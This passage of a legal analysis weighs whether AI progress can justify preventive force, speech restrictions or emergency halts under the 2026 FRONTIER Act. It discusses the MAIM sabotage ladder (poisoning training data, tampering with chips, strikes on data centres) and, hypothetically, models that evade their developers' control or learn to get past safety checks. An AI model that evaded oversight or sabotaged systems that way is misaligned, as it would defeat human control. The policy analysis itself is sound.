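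The evidence of an imminent attack was weaker in 2026 than in 2025. According to Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (2026), Rubio had said shortly before the war that Iran was not enriching uranium, and the director of the National Counterterrorism Center wrote in his resignation letter that Iran posed no imminent threat. The Strauss Center's *Iran Strikes* (2026) reports that Schmitt, who had been open to Israel's argument the year before, concluded in February that an American strike would be unlawful. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) defends the operation and criticizes an "echo chamber" among the operation's critics.

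Canada and Australia supported the attack within hours, while Spain and Italry rejected its legality and China and Russia condemned it. Germany's chancellor said this was not the time to lecture allies. Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) suggests that some governments may be coming to see such attacks as illegal but legitimate, or as self-preservation that the law cannot forbid. These reactions make it less likely that a state will face serious consequences for striking early, but they don't clearly change the law. As Gill points out, silence and expressions of understanding are not evidence that states accept a new legal rule.

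### Why building AI is not an armed attack

Suppose American intelligence officers learn in 2027 that a Chinese company has automated most of its AI research and expects to have a superhuman AI researcher within six months. The officers are sure of the date. The president asks whether the air force may destroy the company's data centres.

The first legal problem is that the company is training a model, not attacking anyone. If a reactor that might supply a bomb did not justify force in 1981, force is even harder to justify against a data centre with many possible uses, most of them peaceful. The International Court of Justice has declined to treat even the possession of nuclear weapons as an unlawful threat in itself. Even perfect evidence of when China will have a capability would not show that China will attack with it.

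The president would therefore need evidence of China's intentions. Israel could cite decades of Iranian statements, but most international lawyers still rejected its case. The available evidence about China concerns a much earlier step, whether its government is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not its guiding aim.

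Capability is also doubtful. Stokes argues that AGI would not automatically give a country geopolitical dominance, because the country would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, and might fail. A nuclear warhead on a missile is ready to use, whereas a model that does excellent research might help to design a weapon that someone would still have to build, test and deploy. Each of those steps would give other countries more evidence of what was coming.

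The self-defence argument is even weaker if the fear is that China will lose control of its AI. Such an accident can kill as many people as an attack, but the government would not have decided to attack anyone. If the AI itself started attacking other countries, a lawyer might compare it to a terrorist group operating from Chinese territory. Many states claim a right to use force against such a group when the host state is unable or unwilling to stop it. That doctrine is disputed, no court has extended it to software, and it would still require an attack that was under way or imminent.

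The Security Council can authorise force against a "threat to the peace" without finding that an attack is imminent, and it could decide that a reckless AI project is such a threat. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, so this route is realistic only for a project in another country that neither wants to protect.

### Does a fast takeoff make this the last chance?

In a *fast takeoff*, AI systems improve their successors so quickly that they go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in months or less. A government might argue that it must strike before the takeoff, because afterwards the rival would be too powerful to resist. This argument is similar to Israel's fear that Iran's bomb program would move underground, and it is the best argument for treating a trend in AI research as an imminent danger.

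Faster AI progress can remove peaceful alternatives, just as it can leave a legislature too little time to pass a law. Suppose two countries need eighteen months to negotiate a treaty with inspections, but acceleration brings a dangerous system in twelve months instead of three years. An official who says that talks can't work in time may then be right, which bears on whether force is necessary.

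But an air force may need only a few weeks to prepare a strike, so in the same example its last chance comes around the eleventh month. Acceleration is a reason to start talks today, since they take longest, but it gives the government little reason to strike now. The last chance to strike could come sooner if the developer moved underground or copied the finished model to many sites. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) estimates that burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one. If that is right, a rival would have years of warning of that move. Copying a finished model takes much less time, so the end of training is a more plausible deadline.

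The deadline also matters only if the defender will be helpless afterwards. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a country destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces in a first strike or build a perfect defence against them. Nobody could test such a plan realistically, and the opponent could use decoys, randomise its movements or disconnect its systems from networks. If Fearon is right, a nuclear-armed country could still deter an attack after its rival had AGI, so the period before AGI would not be its last chance to defend itself. A country without nuclear weapons would have more reason to worry but would be less able to strike a great power.

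Speed also doesn't show intent. Schmitt's test requires an attack to be almost certain. As with the plea of necessity, proving that a system will arrive doesn't make the later steps any more certain, and one of those steps is the rival's decision to attack. Someone who expects any state with a decisive weapon to use it would need evidence about the rival's leaders, which measurements of AI progress don't provide.

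A government should also consider that its rivals could use the same argument. METR's evidence of acceleration concerns an American company. If rapid progress made a rival's AI project a lawful target, China would have a better documented case for striking data centres in the United States than the United States has for striking China's. In a close race, each country could claim that its last chance to stop the other was approaching, and the rule would encourage both to attack first. The Charter gives every state the right of self-defence on the same terms, so supporters of early action could not reserve this right for democracies or for the side with peaceful aims.

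Foreign intelligence agencies would also probably have worse evidence than Anthropic gave METR. Kreps, in the same collection, sees the main danger as a long period of ambiguity before AGI, because governments may misjudge one another's progress and intentions. Karl Mueller of RAND, an American research organisation, adds that a government may attack because it believes a rival is about to gain a decisive advantage, even if this is technically impossible. A legal test that required only a sincere fear of losing the last chance to act would excuse such an attack.

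### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. They argue that powerful states will not let a rival race to superintelligence, whether or not the rival could control it. Any state that tried would expect others to sabotage its project, so it would hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the leading AI powers' position.

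Their ladder of escalation begins with spying. A state could then secretly tamper with a rival's training data or model, or make its chips fail more often. The next steps are open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants, and then missile strikes on data centres, which they think are probably unnecessary. To keep a crisis from spreading, they recommend making the ladder clear in advance, building data centres away from cities and agreeing to inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from ordinary AI services.

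*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) agrees that mutual threats of sabotage may be the default, and observes that countries might police themselves to avoid provoking an attack. If this worked, it could slow a dangerous race without a treaty or a missile strike. Governments would also have a use for trend-based warnings well before they could prove that an attack was coming.

The nuclear analogy is legally misleading, however. Nuclear deterrence usually threatens retaliation after an attack, which may be lawful self-defence, whereas MAIM threatens action in response to research, before any attack. Article 2(4) prohibits threats as well as force, and in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons the International Court of Justice advised that a threat is unlawful if carrying it out would be unlawful. A state would therefore probably break the Charter just by announcing that it would bomb any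 data centre training a superintelligent system. If it kept its plans vague to avoid this, it would lose the clarity that Hendrycks and colleagues consider necessary for deterrence.

Other critics doubt the threats would keep the peace. Mueller notes that many forms of sabotage are hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to punish the saboteur. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the argument's premises, including that China expects to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If Chinese leaders don't believe that, they have much less reason to risk a war. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes replacing threats of preventive war with mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour resilience, and want the United States to prepare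 to withstand AI-enabled attacks whoever develops AGI first.

RAND has also studied when a race for AGI might lead to war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that make preventive war more or less tempting. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* applies such a framework to three scenarios and concludes that war is unlikely. A country that already has AGI is more likely to attack to keep its monopoly than a country without AGI is to attack to prevent one. The more likely attacker would therefore have the weaker legal case, because it would be the stronger side, attacking a rival that was still behind.

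American analysts have begun to discuss the option openly. Stokes recommends that the government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. According to OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics have called the proposal reckless. The exercise itself would be legal, and it might well show officials how little evidence they would have. But a strike before China had AGI would fail every version of the self-defence test except the broadest reading of the 2002 strategy. The United States would also struggle to claim that there was "no choice of means", because, as Stokes notes, the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

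### Where sabotage becomes force

Under international law, whether a hostile act counts as force depends mainly on its physical effects, so two operations that each delay a rival's model by six months can have very different legal consequences.

| Action against a foreign AI project | Probable legal status | What could justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Spying on a developer | International law has no general ban on spying, though the methods may violate sovereignty | Often nothing more is necessary |
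| Secretly corrupting training data | Usually below the level of force, but may be unlawful interference | A countermeasure or, in rare cases, necessity |
| A cyberattack that wrecks cooling equipment or a power plant | Probably force, if the damage is like that of a bomb | Self-defence or Security Council approval |
| A missile strike on a data centre | Force, and almost certainly an armed attack | Self-defence or Security Council approval |

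Stuxnet shows how unclear it is which cyber operations count as armed attacks. The malicious program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant around 2009 and 2010. The *Tallinn Manual*, an influential guide to the law of cyber operations, reports that its experts disagreed about whether Stuxnet was an armed attack. Code that ruined thousands of AI chips would raise the same problem. Code that made a training run produce a mediocre model would damage no equipment, though it might waste hundreds of millions of dollars.

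The classification also determines how the victim may respond. The International Court of Justice reserves the term "armed attack" for the gravest uses of force, but the United States has long claimed a right of self-defence against any unlawful use of force. If Chinese hackers destroyed the cooling system of an American data centre, Washington could therefore claim a right to respond with force, even if the court would disagree. This means sabotage might lead to war even if a government chose it to avoid one.

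Data centres have already become targets in a war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centre facilities in the Middle East in response to the American and Israeli attack, according to Brookings' *The National Security Implications of Building Frontier AI Data Centers Overseas*. Iranian state media said the Bahrain facility was a target because it supported American military operations. Once a war has begun, a data centre that makes an effective contribution to military action can be a lawful target. But this rule belongs to a different body of law from the one governing whether a state may start a war, so it does not support starting a war to destroy a data centre.

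Even sabotage below the level of force needs a justification if it breaches a duty to the other state. The usual justification is that it is a *countermeasure*, a normally unlawful act that responds to another state's unlawful act and aims to make that state comply. No treaty currently forbids training a superintelligent model, so a country can't call sabotage a countermeasure merely because the training is dangerous. If two countries signed a treaty limiting training and one broke it, the other could respond with proportionate sabotage below the level of force. It could still launch missiles only in response to an armed attack or, on the wider reading of Article 51, an imminent one.

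## Brandenburg and limits on speech about or through AI

Governments can also respond to fears about AI by restricting what people say or publish. They might prosecute someone who urges a crowd to burn down a data centre, forbid a researcher to publish a training method, or order a company not to release a model's weights. In the United States, anyone affected could invoke the First Amendment's protection of free speech. *Brandenburg*'s imminence test, the best-known limit on such restrictions, applies only when the government punishes people for urging others to break the law.

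### What prosecutors must prove

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) concerned a Ku Klux Klan leader who invited a television reporter to a rally on an Ohio farm. The reporter's cameraman filmed twelve hooded figures, some armed, around a burning cross. In a speech, Clarence Brandenburg said that if the president, Congress and the Supreme Court kept suppressing white people, "there might have to be some revengeance taken". Ohio convicted him under a 1919 law against advocating violence as a means of political reform, fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to one to ten years in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction.

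The Court held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only if it is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and likely to produce it. Prosecutors must therefore prove intent, imminence and likelihood. A man who tells an angry crowd at a data centre's gate to immediately cut the power cables probably meets the test. He doesn't if he is plainly joking, if he tells the crowd to do it next year, or if his only listeners are security guards who are unlikely to act.

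The U.S. Supreme Court reads "imminent" strictly. In May 1970, a sheriff was clearing antiwar demonstrators from a street at Indiana University when Gregory Hess said loudly that they would take the street "later", or possibly "again". Indiana convicted him of disorderly conduct. In *Hess v. Indiana* (1973), the Court reversed the conviction because his words were at worst advocacy of illegal action "at some indefinite future time". The Court also noted that Hess had not addressed anyone in particular, and that a mere tendency to lead to violence is not enough. Justice Rehnquist, dissenting with two colleagues, thought the words could mean more or less immediate action against the police. That reading was plausible, since "later" might have meant in ten minutes, but the majority resolved the ambiguity in Hess's favor.

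*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) arose from a boycott of white-owned shops in Mississippi. Charles Evers, a civil rights leader, had said in speeches that people who broke the boycott might have their necks broken. The merchants sued, and the state courts held him and others liable for seven years of lost business. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Nearly all the violence in 1966 had come weeks or months after Evers spoke that April, and the trial judge had found none after the 1969 speeches. The Court said that Evers might have been liable for unlawful acts that followed "within a reasonable period", but did not define that period.

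If an event weeks away is usually too distant to be imminent, one forecast for eighteen months away is far too distant. The imminent event must also be a crime that the speaker is urging. Someone who argues that companies should build superintelligence as fast as possible isn't urging a crime, because building it is legal. The test equally protects people who fear AI, so an essayist may argue that somebody will eventually have to sabotage the data centres.

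### From clear and present danger to Dennis

Fifty years before *Brandenburg*, the U.S. Supreme Court was much readier to let the government punish speech. *Schenck v. United States* (1919) upheld the conviction of Charles Schenck, a Socialist Party official who had about 15,000 anti-draft leaflets printed during the First World War. The leaflet recommended peaceful steps such as a petition, and prosecutors did not have to show that it had stopped anyone from enlisting. Justice Holmes asked whether the words created "a clear and present danger" of an evil that Congress could prevent. He called this "a question of proximity and degree" and admitted that the leaflet would have been lawful in peacetime.

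In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Anita Whitney's conviction for helping to organise the Communist Labor Party of California. The majority largely deferred to the state legislature's judgment that such groups were dangerous. Justice Brandeis also voted to uphold the conviction, mainly because Whitney had not argued at trial that there was no danger. But his separate opinion, which Holmes joined, explained why the danger from speech should be imminent before the state can suppress it. If there is time to answer a bad argument, he wrote, the remedy is "more speech, not enforced silence". He would allow suppression only if the harm might occur before people could fully discuss the matter.

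Brandeis also thought that the imminent harm had to be serious. In his example, a state could not make it a felony to join a society that teaches walkers they have a moral right to cross other people's waste land, even if a trespass was imminent.

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court weakened the requirement of a present danger. Prosecutors had charged eleven leaders of the American Communist Party with conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government, but not with planning a particular revolt. The First Amendment Encyclopedia explains that an imminence requirement made such prosecutions awkward, because few if any Communist sympathisers were advocating imminent violence. Judge Learned Hand, who heard the case in the appeals court, avoided this difficulty by restating the test. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Dennis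 v. United States*, he asked how long a government that has discovered such a conspiracy "must wait". He answered that judges should ask whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justifies restricting speech as much as is necessary to avoid it.

Chief Justice Vinson adopted Hand's formula in an opinion for four justices, and the Court upheld the convictions by six votes to two. Vinson argued that the government need not wait until "the putsch is about to be executed". He thought that a disciplined party was ready to strike when its leaders chose, and that world events made the danger worse. In his chemical metaphor, if the ingredients of a reaction are present, the government may act before anyone adds the catalyst. This is close to the last-opportunity reading, and someone who thinks AI research is about to become self-sustaining could use the same metaphor.

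*Brandenburg* overruled *Whitney* but not *Dennis*. In a footnote, the Court said that in *Dennis* it had read the Smith Act to reach only incitement, a generous account of Vinson's opinion. A lawyer can therefore still cite *Dennis*, but a prosecutor can't use its formula to avoid proving imminence when the charge is advocating lawbreaking.

### The arithmetic of a catastrophe

Vinson said that the standard was "not a neat, mathematical formulary", but it can be illustrated with numbers. Let *p* be the probability of the harm, *G* its gravity and *S* the damage that the restriction does to free speech. Hand's formula allows the restriction if *p* × *G* is greater than *S*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *S*/*G*. If a judge considers jailing a speaker to be as bad as ten deaths, the formula allows it when the expected number of deaths is greater than ten.

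| What the speech might cause | Deaths | Probability above which the judge may jail the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| A riot | 20 | 50% |
| A bombing | 1,000 | 1% |
| A pandemic | 10 million | 1 in a million |
| Human extinction | 8 billion | 1 in 800 million |

Nobody can tell whether a speech has more or less than a one in 800 million chance of leading to extinction. A judge who accepts the formula would therefore have little basis for ever protecting a speaker whom the government connects to an extreme danger. Courts faced the same problem in environmental cases such as *Ethyl*, but here a mistake means a prison sentence for expressing an opinion.

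The one safeguard in Hand's formula is that the restriction must be necessary to avoid the danger. Suppose jailing the speaker would remove only a thousandth of the risk, because other people are saying the same thing. Every threshold in the table would then rise a thousandfold. The required probability for the riot and the bombing would be above 100%, so the judge could never jail anyone over them. But the threshold for extinction would still be only 1 in 800,000.

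The formula also omits time. It counts a 1% chance of a bombing tonight the same as a 1% chance of a bombing in twenty years, although in the second case there are twenty years to argue with the bomber or arrest him. Brandeis had treated this difference as decisive.

Justice Douglas, who dissented in *Dennis*, objected mainly to the lack of evidence. The trial had produced nothing about how many Communists worked in power plants or the armed forces, so the U.S. Supreme Court had relied on the general state of the world. He wrote that the Court might as well have outlawed the defendants' speech because the Soviet army was a threat. He noted that Congress had already made seditious conspiracy a crime, so prosecutors could have charged an actual plot if they had found one. Eighteen years later, in *Brandenburg*, Douglas described the threats in earlier cases under the clear-and-present-danger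 test as "often loud but always puny". He and Justice Black wanted to abandon the test.

The best defence of *Dennis* is that some threats are serious, and that a rule designed for pamphleteers might fail against a disciplined group with a foreign sponsor. Douglas conceded part of this when he accepted that speech loses its protection if there is "no time to avoid the evil". He would also have had no doubts about punishing people who taught others how to plant bombs.

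The same arithmetic appears in arguments about AI. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that so many people could live in the future that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction is worth more than saving millions of lives today. Bostrom used the argument to rank the world's problems, not to justify punishing speech. But an official who used it as a legal test would reach the result in the last row of the table.

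Many people who worry about AI think the probability is far from minute. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad. That is a good reason to spend money on safety and to regulate developers, but as a reason to punish speech it would justify too much, because 5% is forty million times the threshold in the table. The formula would also let an official who feared losing an AI race to China jail people who call for a pause, on the theory that they might give an enemy a decisive weapon.

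### Which AI orders restrict speech

*Brandenburg* does not govern an order to stop training a model. Training is mostly running computers, and the government would be trying to prevent what the model might do, not punishing anyone for urging a crime. The imminence test would not apply to the order even if the developer were publishing essays in favour of the project.

A developer might still argue that the order restricts speech indirectly, because the model would have produced text. The Supreme Court has sometimes protected the means of producing speech, as when it struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink in *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983). If a court accepted the argument, it would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), a case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government may regulate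 conduct that also expresses something if it has a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing the message and restricts expression no more than necessary. An order based on a model's ability to break into computers could pass, but one based on the model's political opinions would and should face much stricter review.

First Amendment law is much more relevant when the government tries to stop people from publishing research, code or weights. A scientific paper has strong protection, although instructions for a crime may have less. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, which the murderer had followed. *Brandenburg* did not protect the publisher because the book gave detailed help with murder and did not merely advocate it. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes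 of the case, that it intended to help criminals, and few AI researchers would concede that.

The leading cases on code come from the 1990s, when American export rules required a licence to post encryption software online. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in mathematics, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on his speech. It reasoned that programmers use source code, the version people write and read, to explain ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion. The opinion is influential but not binding, because the court later withdrew it so that more judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

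In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption programs for a course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what the code does under a test like *O'Brien*'s. The Second Circuit relied on the same distinction between expression and function in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), when it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

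Weights are harder to classify. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that they are instructions to a machine, not communication between people. People don't write weights by hand and can't learn much by reading billions of numbers. But researchers study weights to find out how models work, and specialists share other large datasets that ordinary people can't read either. Weights seem closer to a finished program than to Bernstein's source code, so a court would probably let the government regulate them for what they can do. A paper describing the model should keep its full protection.

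Under a test like *O'Brien*'s, the government must show that the harm is "real, not merely conjectural", as the Supreme Court put it in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), and that the restriction will help. It doesn't have to show that the harm is imminent. Tests showing that a model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software would be much better evidence that the harm is real than METR's growth rate.

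*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) gives the government some room to act on predictions. The Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or stop operating it in the United States. It assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. Congress feared that China would use the app to collect Americans' personal data, and the Court accepted this as a reasonable inference even if China had not yet done so. The Court stressed that its holding was narrow, but an agency could still cite the case to defend a restriction on releasing model weights, especially if it feared a named foreign government and could explain how that government would use them.

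The law on what models write is even less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued the company behind a chatbot after her fourteen-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. A federal trial judge in Florida was not prepared to accept that so early in the case, but she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson had emphasised that right in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023). Peter Salib replied in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the output is not anyone's speech, since no person decides to say it.

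The *Brandenburg* test would work poorly for chatbots. If a chatbot told a user to attack a power station tonight, the attack might be both imminent and likely, but the company that made the chatbot would almost never have intended it. A court that applied the test to the company would therefore shield it from liability for nearly everything its model wrote. This is a good reason to judge such cases under ordinary negligence or product liability law, whether or not the output counts as speech for other purposes.

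### Orders not to publish

Courts are particularly suspicious of a *prior restraint*, an order that forbids publication in advance. In 1971 the Nixon administration tried to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) ruled that the government had not met the "heavy burden" of justifying such an order. The six justices in the majority gave different reasons. In the opinion lawyers cite most often, Justice Stewart thought some of the documents should stay secret, but he could not say disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". Justice Brennan's test was stricter and, according to Sacramento State's *New York Times v. US*, required that publication lead inevitably to something like endangering a ship at sea.

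Suppose the government asks a judge to stop a company from posting a model's weights. The damage may well be irreparable, but it is much less likely to be direct or immediate, because someone must first misuse the model, which could take months. "Surely" is the hardest requirement to meet. Even a forecast that gives a 66% chance of catastrophe, like the one calculated earlier for a superhuman AI researcher, falls well short of it.

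One judge did issue such an order because the danger was so grave. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government sued, and Judge Robert Warren forbade publication. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* reports that he saw "no plausible reason" why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war, after which, in a passage quoted in *U.S. v. The Progressive*, the right to publish "becomes moot".

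Warren applied Hand's formula without estimating how likely the article was to cause a war, which Hand would have used to discount the harm. Because the harm he feared was annihilation, almost any estimate would have given the same result. He also used the word "immediate" loosely. He acknowledged that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might let a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though that country would still have needed years and a large industry.

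Warren's reasoning would help a government that wanted to suppress a paper on training methods, because the paper would also be likely to save time for a rival. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions to METR's report. Unlike a company keeping its own secrets, however, a government that silences an unwilling researcher raises a First Amendment problem. Warren could also rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it. A government trying to suppress an AI paper would need a comparable law, and Congress would find it hard to define what is secret when universities around the world teach the basic methods.

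The order also failed in practice. The magazine soon asked Warren to lift it, arguing that "the secret is out" because the main ideas were already public. He refused, but the government dropped the case once other publications printed the information. The appeals court never ruled on whether he was right, so the case is a weak precedent. A court asked to block the release of a model's weights should similarly ask whether anyone can already download an equally dangerous model.

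### What could do the work of counter-speech

Although *Brandenburg* does not apply to AI development, Brandeis's reason for requiring imminence is useful in that context. A court or legislator applying it has to identify the ordinary remedy for the danger in question and ask whether that remedy still has time to work.

For software flaws, the remedy is to fix them before attackers can use them. Suppose criminals will get a model as capable as today's best in eight months, and defenders need six months to fix the flaws it could exploit. If AI progress doubles in speed, the criminals will have the model in four months. The defenders will be two months late if they work at the old pace, but a month early if AI lets them finish in three. Measurements like METR's can shorten the estimate of when criminals will get the model, but they don't measure how long the repairs will take. A trend-based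 warning therefore needs evidence about the remedy as well as the danger.

Safety research and testing are the main remedy for the risk that a future model will deceive or escape its developers. AI may speed up that work too, but companies can't be sure it will, and Brandeis's reasoning assumes that somebody is doing the work. A company that spends almost nothing on safety has a weak claim to more time. Legislation is usually the remedy for risks that no company has a reason to reduce, and AI may speed up legislation least of all.

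Public argument is also a remedy for bad decisions about AI, but Brandeis assumed that people could examine the claims they were debating. They can't when a few companies hold most of the evidence, so the closest equivalent of "more speech" may be a duty for those companies to disclose their test results and the speed of their research. Companies might object that this forces them to speak. American courts are more tolerant of required factual statements in some commercial settings, so a drafter would be wise to ask for data rather than opinions about catastrophe.

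The analogy is weakest where the harm does not depend on a person's decision to act. A listener can always refuse to riot, but if an AI system is itself the source of the danger, nobody can count on a better published argument to prevent the harm. Brandeis's confidence in waiting also depended on being able to punish the first crime afterwards, which is of little use if the first failure could be irreversible.

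Another reason for courts to be strict about limits on speech applies only partly to limits on AI training. Officials have often used claims of danger to silence their critics, as Douglas complained, and a wrongful conviction keeps the speaker from making an argument and the audience from hearing it. A three-month pause in training would cost a company money and delay any benefits from the model, but its executives could still criticize the pause publicly. A court could therefore reasonably accept weaker evidence for the pause than for jailing a speaker, unless the government had singled out a company because of what it said.

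## Imminence clauses in the American AI bills of 2026

Congress could settle many of these arguments by writing an imminence test for AI. In July 2026, House members introduced two bills that would let a federal official halt an AI system, and by the autumn Anthropic was privately circulating a third. Two of the three texts require an imminent risk, but they assign the decision to different people, and the other requires an incident that has already occurred.

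The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), sponsored by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, is the most prominent of these bills. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

### A risk that is "present or impending"

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage.

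Under the bill, the incident counts only if the model also does one of three things. The first is giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

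In this bill, "present or impending" describes the risk of deaths, so the deaths themselves need not be near. If a company releases a model in March that can guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, and experts expect somebody to use it for a mass poisoning within three years, the risk is present in March and the Secretary could act then. Judges had to find this kind of imminence, called risk imminence, in the federal waste law, but this bill writes it into the definition.

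The word "impending" extends the power to risks that do not exist yet but soon will. In January, while the same model is still in training, it can't help anyone make a nerve agent, but the risk is arguably impending. A trend-based warning is most useful at this stage because the rate at which a developer's models have improved is evidence of what the next one will be able to do. The bill sets no limit on how far off an impending risk may be. Pesticide law measures the danger against the length of a hearing, and Congress could add a similar standard to the bill.

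A company's lawyers would object that on this reading "imminent" means almost nothing, since nearly every risk that exists is present. Elsewhere the bill uses "catastrophic risk" without "imminent", as when it requires large developers to send the Commerce Department a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. If every present risk justified an emergency order, a developer that honestly reported one would give the government grounds to shut it down.

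The lawyers could also cite *Bond v. United States* (2014), in which a woman had spread irritant chemicals on the door and mailbox of her husband's lover. The statutory definition of a chemical weapon literally covered the chemicals, but the Supreme Court refused to apply it, partly because nobody would ordinarily call them chemical weapons. The government would answer with *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), in which the Court said that judges must follow a statute's definition even if it differs from the term's ordinary meaning.

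Two other clauses in the bill are probably better guides. Before issuing a first order, the Secretary must give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless "the imminence of the catastrophic risk" leaves no time. Some imminent risks must therefore leave time for notice and a fix, so "imminent" cannot cover only disasters expected within hours. But under the other clause, the licensed evaluators whom the largest developers would have to hire must alert the Secretary within 72 hours if a model falls short of acceptable safety "in a manner that poses an imminent catastrophic risk". Some shortfalls evidently do not pose such a risk, so "imminent" must exclude some risks.

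A sensible judge might include models that exist or are nearing completion and exclude those that a company has only planned. Even this reading is uncertain, because the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that somebody has made available or used in commerce. A developer could argue that a half-trained model does not yet qualify. A court would probably reject that argument because it would leave the power over "development" with little effect, but the sponsors could prevent the dispute by adding the words "or is being trained".

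### Whether faster research fits the definition

AI R&D acceleration is not on the bill's list. A model that does excellent research on its developer's instructions is not evading control, attacking anyone or helping to make a weapon. METR's finding alone would therefore not support an order, however certain it was.

A government lawyer could try to get around this by relying on the bill's use of the indefinite article. The definition concerns the risk that a developer's use of "a frontier model" will contribute to deaths in an incident involving "a frontier model", and it does not say that the two must be the same model. The risky act could then be Anthropic's internal use of today's model to design its successor, and the incident could be the successor's escape. This reading is less strained because the emergency power expressly covers internal use, which is where automated research happens.

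The government would still have to prove most of its case. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the order must describe "with reasonable particularity" the acts or circumstances that create it. An order that described only a doubling in the rate at which Anthropic's models were improving would fail that requirement. An order might satisfy it by identifying a particular research system, the safety checks it had learned to get past and the reasons to expect worse from its successor, but most of that evidence would concern the system's behaviour rather than its rate of improvement.

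The single-incident rule excludes another danger that faster progress might bring. If a model helped two thousand petty criminals rob small businesses online, with each robbery costing $1 million, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single robbery would come near the threshold. The rule prevents the emergency power from being used against ordinary crime, but it also excludes losses that build up gradually.

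The bill excludes harm from information only if the public can already get it from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. A developer therefore couldn't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions. Without that limit, each model released with those instructions would help to excuse later ones.

### "Impending" in cases about the right to sue

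Federal judges already know the word "impending" from the rules on *standing*, which let a person sue only over an injury that is actual or imminent. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that allowed surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. They feared that the government would intercept their conversations with foreign clients and sources, and some had started to travel abroad to talk in person.

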